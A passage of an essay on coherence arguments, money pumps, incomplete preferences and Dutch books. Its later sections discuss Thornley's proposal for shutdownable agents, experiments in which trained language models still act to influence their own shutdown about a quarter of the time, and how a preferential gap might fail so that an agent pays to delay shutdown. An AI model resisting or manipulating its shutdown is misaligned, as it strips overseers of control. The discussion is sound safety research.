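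This pump is non-forcing, meaning the agent's preferences never compel it to go along. In the circle of three trades, the agent strictly prefers each new option to the one it holds, so it can't refuse without acting against a preference. Here it can refuse either swap without doing so. The trader also takes a risk, because the agent may stop after the first swap, when the trader has only exchanged B for A. But an agent that tosses a coin at each step will make both swaps a quarter of the time. To be safe, it needs a way to rule out the second swap after making the first.

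Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has traded A for B will then refuse to trade B for A−. It doesn't prefer A− to B, so it gives up nothing it wants.

He also sketches a proof that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and it prefers Y to Z. The policy could conflict with this preference only by ruling out Y, which it does only if X ≻ Y. Since Y ≻ Z, it follows by transitivity that X ≻ Z, so both remaining options are worse than X. But an agent that looked ahead would have taken X and never faced the choice between Y and Z. Thornley says the proof extends easily to longer sequences.

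### The policy's own preconditions

Thornley lists three assumptions behind the proof. The agent's strict preferences must be transitive, it must know which trades it will be offered, and it must be able to use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and considering them when it makes earlier ones. The agent also has to remember what it turned down. To test the argument fairly, we should examine these assumptions as strictly as Thornley examines completeness.

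If transitivity fails, the policy may conflict with the agent's preferences. Suppose X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, but X ∥ Z. The agent may pass up X, since Z is no worse than X. At the next step, the policy rules out Y, so the agent has to take Z although it prefers Y. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and failures of transitivity appear together in experimental data on people's choices. It adds that no one has yet put a model that allows both into the form shared by the standard theories of risk and uncertainty, or tested such a model against data. Machines may differ from people, but the finding makes it risky to assume that an agent can lose completeness and still meet the other conditions. Thornley also can't use Gustafsson's money pump to defend transitivity, since that pump assumes completeness.

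Critics most often attack the second assumption, that the agent knows the trades in advance. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* imagined an agent that has rejected both X and Y and later, without warning, has to choose between X− and Y−. The policy rules out both. But an agent with complete preferences would be no better off facing the same surprise, because it too could have had something better earlier, so the example doesn't show that gaps in preferences are a disadvantage. To show that, a critic needs a case in which surprises harm an agent with gaps more than a similar agent without them.

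The policy also conflicts with Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability, that only preferences between the options still open should guide an agent. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted on LessWrong, challenges the same assumption in his argument against circular preferences and asks why an agent shouldn't plan over the whole tree of choices.

In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley points out that sticking to a plan requires more of an agent with circular preferences than of one with incomplete preferences. The first must at some point refuse a trade that it strictly prefers, whereas the second only has to use its earlier plan to choose between options that it doesn't rank. Planning is therefore a much better defence of incomplete preferences than of circular ones.

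### A pump that forces the trade

Since the two-step pump is non-forcing, Gustafsson built a longer one, the Precaution Money Pump. It relies on a principle of precaution, roughly that an agent should not pass up one course of action for another that might turn out worse and can't turn out better. He supports the principle by arguing that the mistake in the two-step pump is the first swap, because the agent then turns down something better than it ends up with.

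The agent again starts with A, and now has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. A−− is slightly worse than A−. The choices are:

1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take A−−, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Take B−, or keep A.

We work backwards from step 4, where the agent has a gap and so might choose either option. At step 3 it can have B for certain, while going on might lead to B−, which is worse, and can't lead to anything better than B. By precaution, it therefore takes B. At step 2 it is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and might choose either. At step 1 it can have A− for certain, while going on might lead to A−− and can't lead to anything better than A−. So it takes A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

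This pump compels the agent only if it ignores what it has turned down. Suppose instead that it follows Thornley's policy. At step 4 it won't take B−, because it has turned down B, so it keeps A. At step 3 it is therefore choosing between B and A, and might choose either. At step 2 it won't take A−−, because it has turned down A−. Going on at step 1 therefore leads to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better, so the principle of precaution, which earlier led the agent into the pump, now requires it to refuse A− and so keeps it out.

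Gustafsson's argument for completeness depends on Decision-Tree Separability, which he defends as a requirement of rationality, not as a prediction about machines.

### The pizza contract

Another argument for completeness doesn't involve a trader. In 2019, the AI researcher John Wentworth, who also proved the toy coherence theorem in the previous section, argued that an agent with incomplete preferences could be like a committee whose members each hold a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that such a committee does better by signing a contract that completes its preferences.

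John and David are sharing a pizza. They swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. John's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, and David's for the same toppings are 1, 2 and 3. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can end up keeping mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

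The contract may have to be random for both to gain. Suppose that on 20 of 100 evenings they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy once, and on the other 80 they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni once. If both keep their vetoes, David's average utility is 2.6 and John's is 1.2. If both give them up, John's average rises to 2.6 but David's falls to 2.2, so David won't sign. If instead John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability ¼, they eat anchovy on 80 evenings and pepperoni on 20, on average. David's average is then 2.8, up from 2.6 with both vetoes, and John's is 1.4, up from 1.2.

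Wentworth and Lorell generalise the example. Preferences are strongly incomplete if there are three options A, B and C such that the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Adding preferences at random, with the right probabilities, can shift some probability from A to B without changing the probability of C. If the preferences aren't strongly incomplete, the options fall into tiers, and a utility function represents the preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences that aren't strongly incomplete are stable, because strongly incomplete ones give the agent an incentive to change itself.

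They list several weaknesses. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both will sign. A contract may also have to change as they learn more. One commenter added that some trades can't be reversed. For example, no contract can make it possible to move from a worse outcome to a better one if that would require a dead person to come back to life.

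### Thornley's reply and uncertain trades

In his reply, Thornley pointed out that the loss comes from the veto rule. An agent might instead follow the Caprice Rule, under which it rules out any sequence of trades whose result is worse than that of another available sequence, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If the pair can foresee the offer of pepperoni, they will accept anchovy and then either trade it for pepperoni or stop there, but they won't stay with mushroom. They get the gain without the contract, and their preferences remain incomplete.

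Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades will come. When someone offers to swap John and David's mushroom for anchovy, the two don't know whether anyone will later offer to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. He suspected that the Caprice Rule works mainly because small decision trees are poor models of realistic environments.

Thornley extended the rule to uncertain offers. Suppose an agent holds A and can swap it for B, and there is a 50% chance that it can then swap B for A+. If it would accept the second swap with probability p, the first swap is a lottery that yields A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. The agent compares this lottery with A and chooses whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, Thornley says that neither choice is dominated.

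A commenter disagreed about the last case. Suppose the agent would always accept A+. If the offer comes, swapping is better than keeping A. If it doesn't, swapping leads to B, which is no worse than A. So it seems swapping can only help. Thornley replied that a rule requiring the agent to prefer such a lottery would make its preferences circular. His example uses four gambles, which we can describe with a single coin. The agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B.

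| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B |
| First mixed gamble | B− | A+ |
| A for certain | A | A |
| Second mixed gamble | A− | B+ |

The commenter's rule makes each gamble better than the one below it, because it is better on one side of the coin and not worse on the other. For example, B is better than B− on heads, and B and A+ are incomparable on tails. But the rule also makes the last gamble better than the first, since B+ is better than B on tails. The ranking is therefore cyclic, so an agent with gaps should not adopt the rule. Thornley accepts a weaker rule, under which one gamble dominates another only if its outcome is at least as good on both sides of the coin and better on at least one. If the outcomes are incomparable on either side, neither gamble dominates the other.

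This is a good reply, but whether the first line is true then depends on what counts as a dominated strategy under uncertainty, and philosophers are still working on the principles involved. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) examines a related principle, which compares gambles by their chances of yielding good outcomes.

Thornley also presented a dilemma for anyone who uses money pumps to predict that agents will complete their preferences. If the agent knows about the available trades, it can avoid the loss by following the Caprice Rule. If it doesn't know about them, it won't notice that it has lost anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change. He compared this agent to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

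The dilemma leaves out pressure from outside the agent, since a designer or training process might select the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. Thornley grants this, but shows that completing the preferences still need not help. Suppose the agent chooses A over B with probability p. In one pump it loses if it chose A, and in another it loses if it chose B. If the two pumps are equally likely, its chance of loss is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p. If the first pump has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, a designer can reduce the chance of loss to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule. Whether training removes gaps is a separate empirical question.

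### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's replies describe a rule and apply it to small examples. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves general results about a similar rule. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit doing so. An opportunistic agent is safe from both forcing and non-forcing pumps.

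His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. The agent first discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, and then any remaining plan that it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. It may follow any plan that is left, unless that plan was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In the two-step pump, the plan that leads to A− is worse than the plan that leads to A, so the agent aims for A or B. If it has swapped A for B, A is gone and the plan of taking A− no longer looks worse than the alternative, but the clause about earlier points stops the agent from taking it.

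Petersen proves that agents that follow this rule are opportunistic, and his theorems have preconditions too:

- *The tree.* It has finitely many choices. The agent knows its structure, or at least assigns probabilities to all the ways it might continue.
- *The preferences.* They stay stable, and they contain no circle of weak preferences with a strict preference in it. They need not be transitive.
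- *The beliefs.* The agent's credences are precise numbers.
- *The way of planning.* An agent that makes a new plan at every step is safe under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses backward induction doesn't need this restriction.

The condition on preferences is weaker than Thornley's. For the earlier agent with X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and X ∥ Z, Dynamic Strong Maximality rules out Y because X is better, and Z because Y is better, so the agent chooses X at the start and never faces the conflict. The results also hold for trees of any finite size, which answers part of Wentworth's complaint about small examples. The agent must still plan over the tree, which would be enormous for a realistic environment, but an expected-utility maximiser that plans ahead has the same difficulty.

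So under these preconditions the first line is false, because an agent can avoid every sure loss without having a utility function. Petersen notes that, given further conditions, a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley represents such an agent by a set of pairs of credences and utilities. The agent has a preference between two options when all the pairs agree on it, and a preference gap when they conflict. The coherence argument can still rule out circular preferences that include a strict preference, but it no longer singles out one utility function.

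### Whether such an agent merely looks complete

An agent that remembers its past choices and avoids some options because of them might end up acting as if it had complete preferences. A commenter suggested to Thornley that the Caprice Rule adds a preference each time the agent makes an arbitrary choice. Thornley thought this could complete the agent's preferences only after it had faced a very wide range of options, if ever. He offered a counterexample in which an agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+, an improved version of B. If the first two swaps show indifference between A and B, an agent with complete preferences should prefer B+ to A.

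The commenter answered that an agent that likes A best could make the same trades, since it doesn't have to take the shortest route to A. He is right that a single history can always fit some utility function. But an observer who can run several trials or offer payments can tell the two agents apart. An agent with a gap can refuse to pay anything to exchange a chance of A for a chance of B, and also refuse to pay to exchange it for the same chance of B+. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent in the first case would pay something in the second.

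Petersen makes a similar distinction between the options an agent may choose and the one it does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, so it picks one arbitrarily and starts walking. If it heads for the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it prefers hay to water, and it might pick the water tomorrow. In the comments, Wentworth objected that the agent's preferences still get completed, only later, when it picks a plan. From then on it acts as if it had complete preferences, even though nobody could have predicted which ones.

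The objection matters because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build agents that people can shut down. He proposes giving agents gaps between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to spend resources on pressing a shutdown button or preventing others from pressing it. An agent that arbitrarily chose a plan in which the button stays unpressed, and then defended that plan, would defeat this purpose. Petersen agreed that his rule isn't enough to prevent this and that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements. He had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of them would behave.

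Unforeseen choices can do more to close gaps. An agent might choose B over A, expecting no further choices, and then be offered A− for B. Because it turned down A, it must keep B, even though it has a gap between B and A−. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and proves a bound on it. If the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes, at least one option from each class stays open to arbitrary choice, however many unforeseen choices the agent faces. He left unforeseen choices in trees with chance events for later work.

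The bound assumes that comparability is transitive, so that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The choice between the egg and the album can violate this assumption. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle the choice, but adding a million dollars might. If it did, the owner could compare the egg plus a million with both the album and the egg alone, but still couldn't compare the egg with the album. The bound therefore covers only gaps that no improvement can close, not the more familiar gaps that a large enough improvement can close.

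A last group of critics grants that such agents are possible but finds them unnatural. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* described Thornley's policy as coherence with extra steps. Complete and transitive preferences protect an agent from the two-step pump without any memory or plan. If the agent swaps A for B, it finds B at least as good as A, so it prefers B to A− and refuses the second swap. A designer who cared only about avoiding losses would have good reason to prefer this simpler agent, but one who wanted the gap itself, as Thornley does, would have to accept the added complexity.

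That designer would also have to keep the agent from losing this gap, and Thornley concedes a difficulty with that. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist a change that would reverse the preference, since it would then choose Y. But an agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference for X, because it already finds choosing X acceptable. Thornley considered training agents to maintain their current pattern of preferences, but wrote that he wouldn't want to rely on it.

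## Judging a single exception to the axioms

An agent with preferential gaps may be able to avoid every dominated strategy, but its gaps may also be so minor that an expected-utility maximiser is still a good model of it. This was the view of the critic who, in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, imagined a very powerful AI that satisfies the axioms "except for one tiny thing". Whether he is right depends on the exception. We can judge it by how far it spreads to other choices, how much the agent can lose because of it, and which of the agent's choices it affects.

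### What one gap rules out

A utility function ranks every pair of options, so if an agent's preferences have even one gap, no utility function represents them exactly. This is true however trivial the gap is, so we learn very little from it. Another commenter pointed out that we can take any expected-utility maximiser and construct a slightly more complicated agent that has a gap about something trivial. The new agent has no utility function, but it behaves almost identically to the original. The commenter suspected that we can also turn an agent with gaps into an expected-utility maximiser by filling in its missing preferences.

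To say more, we need a theory of agents with gaps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives he prefers. Without that assumption, they wrote, a theory was still possible, but it would involve "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", and they did not work it out. The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied such a theory. They replace the single utility function with a set U of functions:

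X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every u in U.

This is a multi-utility representation. The agent finds X at least as good as Y only if every function in the set ranks X at least as high as Y, and it has a gap when some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher.

Dubra and colleagues drop completeness, keep transitivity and independence, and strengthen continuity slightly. They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they have a multi-utility representation. The theorem requires the set of prizes to be compact, which any finite set is. So if an agent violates only completeness, the gaps in its preferences have a definite structure, and we can calculate their extent.

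### How far a gap spreads

Suppose there are four prizes, and the agent's set contains two utility functions that disagree only about B.

| Prize | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prize | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Best prize | 1 | 1 |

The first function favours A and the second favours B, so the agent has a gap between them. A small improvement to A doesn't close it. If we replace A with a lottery that yields the best prize with probability 2% and A otherwise, the lottery's value is 0.51 on both functions, still below the 0.53 that the second function assigns to B. If the probability is 6%, the lottery's value is 0.53. The second function then rates it equal to B and the first favours it, so the agent prefers the lottery. The gap therefore has a width of 0.05. When a commenter asked Thornley whether gaps have a size in this sense, he answered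 that they often do, as in the choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, but that they don't have to.

If the agent satisfies independence, its gap between A and B implies gaps between other lotteries. The axiom implies that if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, it still does after we mix the same third lottery into both. Dubra and colleagues also prove the converse, that we can remove a shared part without changing the preference. So if the agent preferred a 1% chance of B to a 1% chance of A, with the worst prize otherwise, it would also prefer B to A. It doesn't, so it has a gap between those two lotteries as well. The same reasoning applies to every probability above zero and every third lottery. The agent with "one tiny" exception therefore either has infinitely many gaps or also violates independence.

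But most of these gaps are very narrow. Let X be a lottery that yields B with probability p, and Y a lottery that yields B with probability q. The two functions differ by 0.05 on the value of B and agree on everything else, so they differ by 0.05 · (p − q) on the value of X minus the value of Y. A gap occurs when one function ranks X higher and the other ranks Y higher. This can happen only if the values of X and Y differ, on each function, by less than 0.05 times the difference between p and q.

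If both lotteries give B the same probability, the agent can always compare them. If one gives B a 1% chance and the other gives it none, there can be a gap only when their values differ by less than 0.0005. For example, the agent has a gap between A for certain and a lottery with a 1% chance of B and a 99% chance of A. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the best prize instead of A is enough to give the agent a preference. If we draw two lotteries over the four prizes at random, with every combination of probabilities equally likely, the agent has a gap between them only about 2% of the time.

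A single utility function can therefore describe this agent quite well. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann looked for functions that give X a higher expected value than Y whenever the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and equal values whenever the agent is indifferent. Such a function may also rank options that the agent does not. Dubra and colleagues show that their axioms guarantee at least one such function. This confirms the commenter's suspicion for any agent that satisfies these axioms, because the function supplies all the missing preferences. In the example, the average of the two functions works, and it puts B at 0.505.

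Nobody could recover the agent's gap between A and B from the average, because the average ranks B above A even though the agent doesn't prefer B to A. But if an observer uses the average to pick the best available option, the agent won't prefer any other available option to it. The agent may still choose a different option, but only if it has a gap between the two. For this kind of exception, the critic is nearly right, because the average makes wrong predictions only where the agent has no preference.

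Even a narrow gap can leave an agent without a preference in choices where we might expect one. At the third step of Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, the agent can take B or go on, and going on leads to either A or B−, a slightly worse version of B. Gustafsson's principle of precaution requires the agent to take B. A commenter objected that B is better than going on only if the agent is sure to end up with B−, or if B is better than every mixture of A and B−. Let B− be worth 0.01 less than B on both functions, and suppose that going on leads to A with probability 99%. Going on is then worth more than B on the first function (0.4997 against 0.48) but less on the second (0.5002 against 0.53), so the gap remains.

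The commenter compared this to someone with no preference between apples and bananas. It would be odd for this person to prefer a banana to an apple merely because choosing the apple carried a tiny risk of getting a slightly worse banana instead. If the person were indifferent, that risk would break the tie. The commenter suspected that the principle of precaution looks plausible because we mistake preferential gaps for indifference.

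### How much an exception can cost

If the agent chooses arbitrarily between A and B once, it gives up at most 0.02 by the first function or 0.03 by the second. It may lose more than that by closing the gap. One participant in the same discussion recalled flipping a coin whenever the difference between the likely outcomes probably wasn't worth the thought. This is sensible when the gap is narrow and the choice is made only once.

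Repeated choices are more dangerous. Suppose the agent also has some pennies, each worth 0.01 on both functions whichever prize it holds. The agent doesn't remember earlier trades, and it accepts any trade unless it strictly prefers what it already has. It starts with A, and a trader charges a penny for each swap.

1. The trader offers B in exchange for A and a penny. Keeping A is worth 0.50. Trading is worth 0.47 on the first function and 0.52 on the second. The functions disagree, so the agent accepts.
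2. The trader offers A in exchange for B and another penny. Keeping B is worth 0.47 or 0.52, since the agent has already paid a penny. Trading is worth 0.48 on both functions. They disagree again, so the agent accepts.

The agent has A again and has lost 0.02 on both functions. All the values in the next round are lower by 0.02, but the differences between them are the same, so the agent will make the same trades until it runs out of pennies. After 25 round trips it has lost 0.50, which equals the difference between A and the worst prize.

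The width of the gap limits what the trader can charge for each round trip. The agent will pay anything less than 0.03 to move from A to B and anything less than 0.02 to move back, so a round trip always costs it less than 0.05. But the width doesn't limit the number of round trips, so a narrow gap doesn't guarantee a small total loss. The total also depends on how often the choice comes up and how the agent chooses when it has no preference.

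The agent loses because it in effect follows the second function when it gives up A and the first when it gives up B. If it followed either function throughout, it would refuse one of the swaps. A commenter on Thornley's post suggested a weaker coherence theorem along these lines, in which we can describe an agent with gaps as rolling a die before each game to choose the utility function it will follow for the whole game. Thornley thought the conjecture sounded right and said it roughly matched an existing theorem. An agent that plays this way can't lose to the pump, and neither can one that follows Thornley's policy of refusing anything worse than an option it has turned down.

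John and David's veto rule, under which they make only the trades they both prefer, would also stop the pump. But an agent that follows this rule misses gains, and if such offers recur, the missed gains can add up just as the pennies lost to the pump do.

An exception can therefore be harmless either because nobody offers the agent trades that would exploit it, as with the forgetful agent, or because a suitable policy protects the agent whatever trades it is offered. A participant in the discussion argued that the critic's "one tiny thing" covers only the first kind. If incoherence is a weakness that others could exploit, we might still expect very capable machines to have no obvious weaknesses, and so to look coherent to us. But if an agent can have gaps that nobody could exploit even in principle, it has no need to keep them small or hidden.

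### Exceptions that spread without limit

Some exceptions affect more of an agent's choices than the gap between A and B does. Grace describes an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, however many apples and dollars it already has. This seemingly small inconsistency about the price of apples affects everything the agent can buy.

Suppose we plot apples on one axis and dollars on the other. If an apple is worth $1 to the agent, we can draw a line through all the combinations it finds equally good, and other lines for better and worse combinations. An agent with only these preferences is willing to trade along a line, but will never accept a move to a worse one. If an apple is also worth $2 to the agent, a second set of lines with a different slope crosses the first. By switching between the two sets, the agent can get from any combination to any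 other through trades it is willing to make.

For example, an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, can buy two apples for $1 each and sell one for $2, which leaves it with one more apple and the same amount of money. It can also sell an apple for $1 and buy it back for $2, which leaves it a dollar poorer. It is indifferent at every step, so it is implicitly indifferent among all combinations of apples and dollars. The problem extends to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, it is worth one apple when apples are valued at $2 and two apples when they are valued at $1. Grace compares this to a contradiction in logic, from which every statement follows.

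Grace wasn't sure whether all incoherent agents are like this, and thought that some might have only a restricted region of incoherence. The agent with a gap between A and B shows that they can. It too values the same thing in two ways, putting B at both 0.48 and 0.53. The difference is that indifference is transitive and gaps are not. If $1 is as good as an apple and an apple is as good as $2, transitivity implies that $1 is as good as $2, so an agent that also prefers more money to less violates transitivity as well. By contrast, our agent has a gap between A and B, and another between B and A minus a penny, but it still prefers A to A minus a penny. The trader may take both agents through a cycle of trades, but the agent with the gap can recognise that the cycle leaves it worse off.

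The apple trader could protect itself by buying an apple only for $1 or less and selling one only for $2 or more, like a currency dealer who quotes separate buying and selling prices. It would refuse some trades, such as any sale at $1.50, but no series of trades could leave it with the same apples and less money. It could still accept very good offers. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* noted that an agent that can't compare an apple with a banana may still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

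Refusing certain trades can also keep an inconsistency that the agent never repairs from affecting its other preferences. Suppose its two prices for an apple are in cinema vouchers instead of dollars, and it never exchanges apples or vouchers for anything else. It is then implicitly indifferent among all combinations of apples and vouchers, but its preferences about bread and money are unaffected. People who refuse to put a price on friendship or religious duty may likewise keep confusion about those things from spreading to their other preferences, and vice versa. Inconsistencies involving money are much harder to contain because people exchange it for almost everything.

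This is also why an agent that will pay to go round a circle of preferences about ice cream can't be incoherent about ice cream alone. Suppose the agent will pay a penny each time to swap strawberry for vanilla, vanilla for chocolate, and chocolate for strawberry. No fixed cash values for the flavours can match these preferences, for the same reason that no utility function can. So the agent's preferences between ice cream and money must also have gaps or inconsistencies.

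### Where the exception lies

We can't tell from an exception's width and spread which predictions depend on it. Suppose a machine has a gap in its preferences between two desserts, so it may pick either one. It can still use money to buy both, and it gets neither if someone switches it off. If we already had reason to expect it to acquire money and resist shutdown, this gap gives us no reason to change our minds. By contrast, Thornley's proposed gap between earlier and later shutdown would change these predictions.

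In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out the theorem behind the proposal. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including that its preferences are transitive and that it plans by backward induction. He shows that, under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

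An agent with complete preferences can avoid both kinds of interference only by being exactly indifferent. But then a slightly better opportunity after the shutdown time would give it a reason to interfere. A gap in its preferences can remain despite such improvements, so the designer needs the agent's preferences to be incomplete.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) recommend training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. An agent that will shut down on Tuesday prefers to earn more money by then, but it has no preference between any trajectory that ends on Tuesday and any that ends on Friday. Its preferences between trajectories of the same length make it useful. Thornley and colleagues say that its lack of preference between different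 lengths will "plausibly" stop it from spending resources to make one length more likely than another.

The word "plausibly" is needed because an agent with a gap between two options may choose either one. The forgetful agent in the money pump paid a penny to move between options it couldn't compare, and a machine that chose the same way might pay to delay its shutdown. The proposal therefore also requires that the machine keep its money when it has no preference.

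This gap is also much larger than the one between A and B. The agent doesn't prefer the later trajectory, however much better it becomes. To represent such preferences, we need a set of functions in which some rate the later shutdown far above the earlier one and others rate it far below, with no limit on the difference. The gap affects every choice that could change the time of shutdown, which may be a large share of a capable machine's important choices.

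Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train this lack of preference into simple game-playing agents and large language models. Their reward function penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which encourages it to choose between lengths at random. They then tested the language models in a new setting, where a model could give something up to influence when its shutdown occurred. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for Alibaba's Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Meta's Llama. For both models, the share of prompts on which influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to at most 1%. The trained models still chose to influence the shutdown about a quarter of the time, which is some way from the neutrality that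 the proposal requires.

Thorstad objects that the gap makes agents perform worse. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because it can collect more coins in a longer game. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time. Suppose the short game yields one coin and the long game yields nine. A neutral agent that chooses each half the time collects five coins on average, while the ordinary agent collects nine. Adding coins to the long game increases this difference without limit, but with two lengths the neutral agent always gets at least half of what the ordinary agent gets.

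Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't include this loss, because it compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. On this measure, their game-playing agents did better than conventionally trained ones, by 11% with one training algorithm and 18% with another. But an agent can get a perfect score while choosing the short game half the time. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes, because he will have more money if he doesn't, whether or not he goes to jail. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely, and the agent similarly ignores its power to extend the game. Thorstad adds that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

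Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how likely machines are to resist shutdown without the gap. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, because it leaves out what an agent learns when people ask it to stop. An agent that cares about human preferences might take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and so choose to shut down even if its preferences are complete. He grants that an agent that cares little about what people want would not respond this way, but argues that those who expect such agents need to defend that expectation.

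The neutral agent loses nothing by its own preferences when it plays the short game, because it doesn't prefer nine coins in a long game to one coin in a short one. Its owners do lose, because they wanted the coins. Coherence arguments cover only losses by the agent's own preferences, so a designer can't use them to judge whether this exception makes the owners lose too much.

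## Measuring how far beliefs are from coherence, and whether closer is better

A money pump can take more money from an agent on each round trip when the gap in its preferences is wider. Incoherent beliefs also expose an agent to losses that grow with the size of the fault. Incoherence is easier to measure in beliefs than in preferences because credences are already numbers, though economists also measure incoherent preferences using data on people's choices. If one forecaster's credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.03 and another's add up to 1.9, both break the laws of probability, and the usual Dutch book theorem doesn't distinguish between them. Graded versions do, but they don't settle whether the first forecaster is better off for being closer to coherence.

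### The Dutch book theorem and its mirror image

The axioms of probability require that every credence lie between 0 and 1 and that a tautology have credence 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one of them is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. By the Dutch book theorem, violating any of these axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss.

The bets are again tickets, each worth $1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise, and an agent with credence q in the claim considers q dollars a fair price at which to buy or sell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe for each axiom:

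- *Credences outside the range.* An agent with credence 1.1 in a claim will pay $1.10 for a ticket that can't be worth more than $1. An agent with a negative credence will pay someone to take a ticket that the agent may then have to honour.
- *Tautologies.* An agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology will sell for 90 cents a ticket that is certain to cost it $1.
- *Incompatible claims.* Suppose that rain and snow can't both fall tomorrow, and that the agent's credences are 0.3 in rain, 0.2 in snow and 0.4 in one or the other. A trader sells the agent the first two tickets for 50 cents and buys the third for 40 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the agent loses ten cents. If the third credence were above 0.5, the trader would reverse all three bets.

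The threat of a guaranteed loss is a reason to satisfy the probability axioms only if satisfying them removes the threat. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if an agent's credences satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets priced at those credences guarantees a loss.

The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that incoherent credences always allow a guaranteed gain as well as a guaranteed loss. An agent with credence 0.60 in rain and 0.43 in no rain will pay $1.03 for a pair of tickets that is worth exactly $1, but it will also sell the pair for $1.03, which gains it three cents whatever the weather. Any set of bets that guarantees a loss guarantees a gain when the two sides swap places, and Hájek called the reversed set a Czech Book. If a possible sure loss is a reason to be coherent, a possible sure gain seems to be an equally good reason not to be.

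Hájek also supplied the usual repair, which assumes that an agent accepts bets it considers favourable as well as bets it considers fair. A coherent agent with credences 0.60 and 0.40 will then buy the two tickets for 55 and 35 cents and gain ten cents for certain. Coherent agents can therefore make guaranteed gains too, but only incoherent agents can face a guaranteed loss at prices they find acceptable. The repair restores the asymmetry but doesn't make the loss any more likely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent may never meet a clever trader, and can refuse to bet if it does.

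### How much an incoherent agent can lose

The three-cent loss depends on the size of the tickets. If each were worth $1 million, the same credences would cost the agent $30,000. To compare two agents, we have to divide the loss by some measure of the bets' size, or limit the bets.

*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) treats each bet as an investment by both sides and divides the sure loss by what one side puts in. Two $1 tickets have a total stake of $2, of which the agent contributes the price, $1.03, and the trader contributes the other 97 cents. The sure loss is 3 cents, so the rate of loss is 0.03/1.03, or about 0.029, from the agent's side and 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031, from the trader's. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) adds a neutral viewpoint that divides the loss by the total stake, which gives a rate of 0.03/2,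 or 0.015.

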